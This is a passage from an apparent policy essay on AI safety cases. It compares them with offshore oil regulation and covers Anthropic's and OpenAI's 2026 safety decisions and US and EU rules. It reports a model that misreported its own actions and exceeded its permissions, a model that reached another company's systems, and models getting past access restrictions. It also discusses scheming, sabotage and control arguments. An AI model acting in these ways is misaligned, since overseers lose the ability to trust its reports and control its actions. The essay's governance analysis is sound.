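Major accidents are too rare to show whether safety cases reduce them. If an industry would otherwise have a disaster like Piper Alpha once every 20 years on average, and safety cases halved that rate, the chance of 20 years without a disaster would rise from 37% to 61%. A clean record would therefore be only weak evidence that safety cases work. Researchers would need about 360 years of records to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual level of statistical significance.

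Researchers therefore count smaller events, such as leaks, which are common enough to show a trend. Acheampong and colleagues list 4,294 leaks in British waters between 1992 and 2012. But a fall in leaks doesn't necessarily mean an equal fall in disasters. Better refuges, for example, save lives only after a leak has become a fire, so their benefit wouldn't appear in the leak figures.

The other difficulty is that safety cases arrived together with other reforms. After Piper Alpha, the government moved offshore safety to a different regulator and brought in new rules on valves, fires and emergencies. Companies automated more of the work and put fewer people on the platforms, which lowers expected deaths even if a fire is just as likely. Some companies also started improving safety before 1992 because they expected the safety case regulations. Comparing the years before and after 1992 would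 therefore credit safety cases with some improvements that had other causes, and miss some that safety cases had prompted early.

None of the studies above compares similar systems, or similar teams, with and without a safety case. The regulations covered every installation in British waters, so there was no comparison group there.

### What carries over to AI

Supporters of AI safety cases often mention their use in other industries. Feakins and colleagues point out that this is a good argument only if AI developers also adopt those industries' methods. A developer that calls its argument a safety case but relies only on tests at release can't cite the North Sea record as support.

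Some lessons don't depend on the technology. The older platforms gained most from the new regime, probably because they fell furthest short of current standards. AI companies may be in a similar position, since Anthropic's first attempt at this kind of safety argument uncovered a neglected problem with file permissions. The people who run the system every day should help write the case. Somebody also has to check that developers make the improvements they promise, as HSE's inspectors did offshore. The Nimrod crash is a warning against treating a long period without accidents as proof of safety. A developer would make a similar mistake if it relied on months of uneventful public use without checking how close the model came to causing harm.

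Other industries have three advantages that AI developers mostly lack:

- **Stable designs:** An oil platform may operate for decades, and under the 1992 regulations its operator normally resubmitted the safety case every three years. An AI developer may replace its model within months, before anyone has finished reviewing the case.
- **Failure statistics:** Offshore operators report leaks to a central database, and engineers can use such records to estimate how often a fire will start. AI developers have no comparable record. They could begin one by agreeing on definitions of minor incidents, such as a model getting past its access restrictions, and reporting each one.
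- **Trained reviewers:** HSE had a whole division to assess offshore cases, and its staff included people like Baily who had written or assessed cases in the nuclear industry. Cheng and colleagues' participants found experienced people scarce even in industries that had used safety cases for years. Few people know both AI and safety engineering well, and many of those who do work for the developers.

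Unlike offshore engineers, AI researchers can copy a system exactly. They could plant the same hidden dangers in several copies of a model and its surrounding software, ask some teams to write a safety case and others to do an ordinary hazard analysis, and count how many dangers each group finds and fixes. This experiment would test whether writing a safety case helps a team find the mitigations it is missing, though not whether safety cases prevent disasters.

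## Arguments for and against wider adoption

The offshore record isn't enough to decide whether AI developers should have to write safety cases, so the dispute depends largely on how AI companies are likely to behave. Several decisions Anthropic and OpenAI made in 2026 give some evidence about that.

### Finding hidden assumptions

The usual argument for safety cases is that writing the reasoning down exposes its gaps. Buhl and colleagues add that a safety case lets people who disagree about a model identify which claim they disagree about, and lets the developer see how much it matters when a safeguard fails.

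In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite of its safety framework, gives the example of the company's 2025 report on its safeguards against biological and chemical misuse, which he worked on. He says that collecting the information in one place helped the team understand where its biggest weaknesses were and which parts of the argument the rest depended on. The report also affected later decisions. When staff considered exempting someone from the classifiers, people often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next update.

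Ryan Greenblatt shares Leveson's worry that arguing for a system's safety biases the people who do it. In Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, he adds that a company would very likely go ahead even without a good case, so its staff would be under pressure to make the case look as good as possible. Karnofsky felt similar pressure under Anthropic's old framework, which would have obliged the company to pause or slow down on its own if it admitted that a model had crossed the next threshold. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions, but describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that its models lacked the relevant abilities.

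As a remedy, Buhl and colleagues suggest that a regulator could also receive a "risk case" from a third party, arguing the opposite of the developer's safety case. This would help with bias in the writing, but Karnofsky's account suggests that the pressure came mainly from the consequences of an unwelcome conclusion, which a change of format doesn't remove. Anthropic, for example, used a risk report to tell the public that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research, and METR still thought the wording too favourable.

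### The burden of proof

A safety case presumes that a system is unsafe until its developer shows otherwise, whereas under ordinary testing a developer may release a model if nobody has found a serious problem. The difference matters because the developer controls most of the evidence. Greenblatt raises this as an objection to his own view, arguing that AI companies can hide awkward evidence or avoid looking for it, so they benefit if the public debate is about whether anyone has compelling evidence of danger.

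Greenblatt agrees that developers should carry the burden of proof, but doubts that a failure to demonstrate safety would alarm anyone enough to act. Karnofsky gives a real example of this difficulty. In May 2025, Anthropic turned on its stricter safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk of biological and chemical misuse was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects developers to spend a long time unable to make a strong case either way, and thinks a company that paused on its own during that time would mostly look as if it were raising a false alarm.

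Still, the example favours putting the burden of proof on developers. If Anthropic had waited for proof of danger, it would have gone at least nine months without the stricter safeguards. The rule worked because it required classifiers and better security, which the company could afford, rather than a halt of unknown length. A regulator could apply the same principle by requiring extra safeguards when a safety case falls short, and blocking a release only when the developer can't provide them.

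Buhl and colleagues also describe a weaker arrangement, in which developers submit safety cases but the regulator can't penalise them or restrict a release. Regulators would gain experience before they had to make decisions, and could ask for enforcement powers later if the evidence of serious risk grew.

### Flexible arguments or fixed rules

Besides going out of date, rules that name particular safeguards give developers no reason to do more than the rules require. They also leave the regulator to work out what is safe, although the developer usually knows more about its own system. Buhl and colleagues think these problems are worse for frontier AI than for most industries, because experts have little confidence in any fixed set of precautions. They also think the few companies involved have the resources for the extra work of writing safety cases.

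Buhl and colleagues also identify advantages of rules over safety cases. Rules are public and fairly short, so outsiders can check whether a company is following them. Safety cases are long, technical and partly confidential, and whether one passes depends on the reviewer's judgement, so developers are less certain about what the law requires. A regulator that never has to specify good practice may also come to depend on companies for its expertise. They can't say which approach is easier to game, because rules have loopholes and a subjective review may let a weak case through.

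Regulators can combine safety cases with prescriptive rules. They can require specific safeguards where they understand the danger, ask developers of frontier models for safety cases, and turn the best practices from those cases into rules for later models. The British government did something similar for offshore oil and gas when it required emergency shutdown valves in a regulation separate from its safety case rules.

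A possible AI equivalent is isolation during training. After one of its models reached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI decided that it should train frontier models without live internet access. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how OpenAI uses three kinds of barrier and has its strongest models try to break through them. A regulator could require that kind of test now, without waiting for each developer to identify the need for it in its own safety case.

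### Whether strong cases can be ready in time

Greenblatt's main objection is that companies won't be able to write good enough cases for the systems that matter most. He considers a strict standard that requires a company's lifetime chance of causing an existential catastrophe to be below about 0.25%. If companies build AI within four years that outperforms top human experts at nearly all cognitive work, he gives them less than a 20% chance of meeting this standard.

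One obstacle is that a company would have to protect its model weights from the best state hackers. The research organisation RAND has said that nobody can currently do this, and Greenblatt thinks that trying would cripple a company's productivity.

The other obstacle is ruling out scheming, in which a model hides its aims from its developer. Greenblatt thinks there is perhaps a 15% chance that the evidence will look very favourable, and even then he would put the probability of scheming at around 3%. Getting from 3% to 0.25% takes a twelvefold reduction. A tenfold reduction would still leave 0.3%, and he sees a 40% chance that a control argument can't provide even that much with an acceptable burden.

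Earlier AI systems might speed up the safety work. Greenblatt estimates that, on optimistic assumptions, they would add the equivalent of six years of research. Five of those years would come from systems capable enough to need safety cases of their own, at least to show that they weren't sabotaging the work.

Joshua Clymer is more hopeful than Greenblatt. He thinks companies could already give strong assurance about the kind of misuse that Anthropic's safeguards address. He also thinks that with a couple of years of careful research, developers might become more than 90% confident that a superintelligent system was safe, by using each trusted system to help check the next. But he doesn't expect high assurance against extinction-level threats from vastly superhuman AI for at least five years, so he and Greenblatt disagree less than they seem to.

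Buhl and colleagues reply that if nobody can write an adequate safety case for a system, nobody should deploy it. On this view, the difficulty lies in making the system safe, and trying to write the case only exposes it. This is a good answer if somebody has the power to stop the release and would use it.

The objection is much weaker when a developer uses a safety case to plan its work. Greenblatt's own estimate could help with this planning, since it identifies security and scheming as the two obstacles. He accepts that an organisation might reasonably write safety cases to better direct its own safety work.

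### Careless companies and cheap measures

Voluntary safety cases have the least effect on the companies that most need them. Greenblatt thinks an obligation to write safety cases would encourage some investment in safeguards, but not much, especially at less responsible companies. Even a careful company has to spend its resources much as its rivals do to stay competitive. A law could bind every company, but he doubts governments would act quickly or strictly enough.

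Karnofsky is more optimistic about public pressure. Once several companies publish their assessments, outsiders can compare them, and a thin report will look bad beside a thorough one. How much this matters depends on how worried the public is.

Buck Shlegeris criticises safety researchers for concentrating on unusually favourable political conditions. He thinks they do so because company staff would make their employers look reckless by describing honestly how little delay those employers would tolerate, and because people outside the companies fear that discussing a low standard openly will make it more acceptable. If he is right, a ranking of mitigations should take into account the burden each one places on the developer, since even an excellent safeguard reduces no risk if nobody adopts it.

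Anthropic's experience is mixed. Karnofsky believes the company would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks without something like its framework, because the work needed help from many teams with other priorities. The framework's security standard worked less well, leading the company to concentrate on protecting model weights, especially by limiting how much data could leave its network. Karnofsky worries that this took effort away from many small, unglamorous improvements that would have helped against a wider range of attacks.

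The next requirements were worse, since they implied protecting the weights from state-backed attackers, perhaps within two years. Staff could either try measures that were unlikely to work or make ordinary improvements and hope that the deadline was far off. Karnofsky concluded that a target motivates people best when it's ambitious but achievable. This matters for developers who derive targets from a safety case, because the safeguards it requires may not be feasible. They can keep such safeguards on the list and set a nearer goal for the current year.

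### Cost and slow review

Buhl and colleagues distinguish the cost of managing risk well from the cost of documenting it. Managing risk well is a large cost only for a developer that wasn't already doing it properly, and templates can reduce the cost of documentation.

Clymer still considers publishing a comprehensive safety case more work than it's worth. He points to the nuclear industry, where safety cases run to hundreds of pages and reviews are very slow. He also thinks the term "safety case" is a disadvantage in the United States, where people associate it with European regulation, and suggests calling the documents "risk assessments".

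The pace of AI development makes delay a bigger problem. Anthropic's pilot report took six months, whereas OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra about a month after its predecessor. A developer can't write a new case from scratch at that rate. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) suggests that one analysis could cover a broad category of models. The developer would then have to check which claims a new model puts in doubt and revise only those. This is much less work, but it depends on noticing the important differences between models.

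### Risk reports as an alternative

Greenblatt proposes that companies be open about risk mainly by publishing a risk report. It would gather all the important evidence about current and near-future risk, including incidents, broken commitments, interviews with employees, and risks the company lacks the evidence to rule out. The writers would present the strongest arguments for and against there being a serious risk, and wouldn't have to reach a verdict. Independent experts would read a version with little or nothing removed, comment on it publicly and judge whether the redactions were reasonable. Ideally, outsiders working inside the company would write the report.

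Clymer favours risk reports over safety cases in the near term. He thinks reports are easier to produce and more politically realistic, because requiring safety cases would restrict AI development much more. He also thinks companies would provide more useful transparency by reporting the risks they observe than by trying to convince everyone that their systems are safe.

Safety cases and risk reports are compatible, but they can lead to different priorities. Greenblatt suggests that a company could include a safety case in its risk report for others to criticise, and wants companies to say when they can no longer argue convincingly for a high degree of safety.

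| | Safety case | Risk report |
|---|---|---|
| Why a mitigation gets attention | The top claim fails without it | It would reduce a risk that the report describes |
| What tends to come first | The weakest load-bearing claim | The largest remaining risk or the latest incident |
| When the work can stop | When the top claim holds | No fixed point |
| What the reader may miss | Risks outside the top claim | Whether the mitigations are enough together |

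Suppose the database company has three pathways with yearly risks of 0.0015, 0.0004 and 0.0003, which total 0.0022, just above its limit of 0.002. The company could cheaply remove the smallest risk, bringing the total to 0.0019 and making the top claim true. Or it could install a scanner that cuts the largest risk by 60%, bringing the total to 0.0013. A team that only wants its safety case to pass will remove the smallest risk. A team working from a risk report is more likely to notice that one pathway causes most of the risk, but the report doesn't oblige it to act.

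If a safety case only has to show that risk is below a limit, the company can stop reducing risk once it reaches that limit. Adding a duty to reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable avoids this problem. A risk report may not show what the company will do about the risks it describes, unless the company also has to publish a plan.

Anthropic took the second approach in February 2026. Its policy requires the company to write a risk report every three to six months, giving the remaining risk for each threat and its reasons for thinking that the benefits justify that risk. The dated goals are in the separate roadmap. Karnofsky thinks the company will find it easier to be honest in these reports because an unwelcome conclusion no longer has such extreme consequences for it.

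### What Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2026

Critics mainly predict that companies would go ahead without a convincing safety case. Anthropic partly confirmed this on 24 February 2026, when it replaced its safety framework. The old version committed the company to pausing if it couldn't implement the required mitigations before its models reached the next level. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company dropped that commitment but did not lower any of its existing mitigations.

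Anthropic explained that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. It now keeps one list of what it will do regardless of its competitors and another of what the whole industry should do. The second list includes making a "strong argument" that the risk from each dangerous capability is contained, which is effectively a safety case.

If Anthropic has a significant lead over its competitors, it still promises to delay development until it can make such an argument. If all its frontier competitors can already make strong arguments, it promises to delay until its own safeguards at least match theirs. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified in its change log that it also remains free to pause whenever it sees fit.

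The company says its industry-wide recommendations remain the "north star" for planning its mitigations. So it still uses the demanding argument to guide its own work, though it no longer requires that argument before going ahead.

OpenAI's decisions point partly the other way. In August, the company told Axios that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in its upcoming model Astra (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). It paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements, and its framework required it to slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the Hugging Face incident as a second reason. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks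 on models intended for release, and that its largest planned training run remained on hold.

OpenAI later concluded that Astra did have critical hacking ability, the first of its models to reach that level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened and tested protections.

In late September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model sometimes failed to tell users accurately what it had done and tended to do more than it had permission to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

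These decisions show that companies sometimes hold back a model for safety reasons, but they are consistent with Greenblatt's prediction that competition would allow only short delays and that no company would give up building very powerful AI for lack of a strong safety case. The known delays mostly lasted weeks. In November, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. A pause long enough to meet Greenblatt's standard would probably last years.

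The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is also weak evidence about safety cases, because OpenAI had found specific faults in the model, and a model that misreports its work is a poor product. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, attributed the decision to the normal course of business.

The August decision is a better test because OpenAI acted before it knew that Astra was dangerous. It had set a threshold in advance, could not show that the model was below it, and had specific safeguards to work on. Anthropic's decision in May 2025 followed the same pattern. Both companies accepted the burden of proof when doing so led to a list of safeguards they could feasibly implement.

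OpenAI has since gone further than Anthropic in using the term. According to Business Today's *'No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness'*, Altman said in September that the company now prepares safety cases before certain training runs that it expects to increase a model's abilities significantly. At that stage, a safety case can still change the training itself, as Feakins and colleagues wanted. OpenAI said in November that its new requirements, which include safety cases and stronger evidence of aligned behaviour, slow its releases. It did not say how much of the delay comes from the safety cases.

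### What the rules require

No American law examined here requires a developer to argue that its mitigations make a model safe enough, but the European code of practice comes much closer to requiring this.

| Rule | What developers have to do | Argument from mitigations to a safety claim? |
|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | Publish and follow a safety framework, summarise risk assessments for new models, report serious incidents | No, mainly disclosure |
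| New York's RAISE Act | Broadly the same, with faster incident reports | No, mainly disclosure |
| Illinois | Undergo audits | No, audits |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Justify to the regulator why the risks of each covered model are acceptable | Yes, though not in a set format |
| White House accord | Form internal safety teams, hire outside auditors and meet minimum standards for internal controls | No, audits and internal controls |

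California's law has applied since January 2026 and places its fullest duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework describing how they assess catastrophic risks, apply mitigations and check whether those mitigations are adequate. The law doesn't set a level of safety for them to reach, but it requires them to follow their framework and forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The state can therefore enforce a mitigation that a company includes in its framework, even if the company never explains why the mitigation is sufficient.

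New York's law follows the same model and takes effect in January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days.

Audits, as in Illinois, check whether a company does what it promised. An auditor who compares a company's conduct with its framework may find that a filter was switched off. This would have helped with Anthropic's unfiltered contractor platforms. But the auditor could still approve a company that carefully follows an inadequate framework.

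The European code is voluntary, but following it is a recognised way to meet legal duties under the EU's AI Act. Signatories must decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable. For each of their most capable models, they must then give the regulator a report that explains why the risks are acceptable, states the safety margins and describes foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. These amount to a safety case's top claim, argument and list of defeaters. But the code doesn't require developers to lay out their reasoning as a tree of claims, so a regulator may still have to work out which mitigations the justification depends on.

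Meeting these rules can lead a company to keep two sets of documents. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), which explains how the company's practices fit the Californian and European requirements. OpenAI still uses a separate Preparedness Framework for its own decisions, and that document may define catastrophic risk differently. There are sensible reasons to keep both, but a company that does so should check that they rely on the same safeguards.

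Companies signed the White House accord, a set of voluntary commitments, in September 2026. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Those writing the standards could still ask companies to explain how their controls limit particular harms, which would bring the accord closer to a safety case with little extra work.

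### New proposals and possible reviewers

The 2026 proposals mostly concern testing and independent checks. OpenAI backed a group of California bills that included SB 813, on infrastructure for independent safety assessments; AB 1405, on standards for AI auditors; and AB 1864, on safeguards against AI-enabled biological threats.

Amodei's November essay outlines a broader federal law. Frontier developers would have to carry out risk assessments, accept outside testing and have evaluators inside their companies. They would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, and the government could block risky training. Amodei asks for risk assessments, not safety cases, but a government that can block a training run needs some way to decide when the risk is low enough. A safety case is one obvious way, because the company would have to state the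 claim the government is judging.

If safety cases were widely adopted, somebody would have to review them. The EU's AI Office already receives justifications from companies that signed the code. In Britain, the AI Security Institute has the most experience with the method, though it doesn't license models. The United States has no public body whose job is to accept or reject a developer's safety argument. According to thezvi, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027. It could write common requirements, but it would be judging the companies that founded it.

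Paid auditors have a similar conflict of interest. Anthropic's policy rules out reviewers whose revenue and success depend entirely on continued work with Anthropic and similar companies. It also bars reviewers with a financial stake in the company and calls for public comments within 30 days. A regulator could apply the same conditions to the auditors companies are now hiring.

Buhl and colleagues say a public reviewer would need expertise in both AI and risk assessment, access to the models, secure storage for confidential documents, and the power to demand information. The reviewer might have to pay more than governments usually do to attract people from the industry. Buhl and colleagues suggest starting with a provisional body that only gives advice, and letting it make decisions once it has enough capacity. Developers would also need a way to appeal.

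The workload of reviewing safety cases looks manageable. If six developers each released four models a year and each case took a team eight weeks to review, the reviewer would need about four full-time teams. It would need two or three if it spent eight weeks a year per company on the safeguards shared by all that company's models, and three weeks on what was new in each model.
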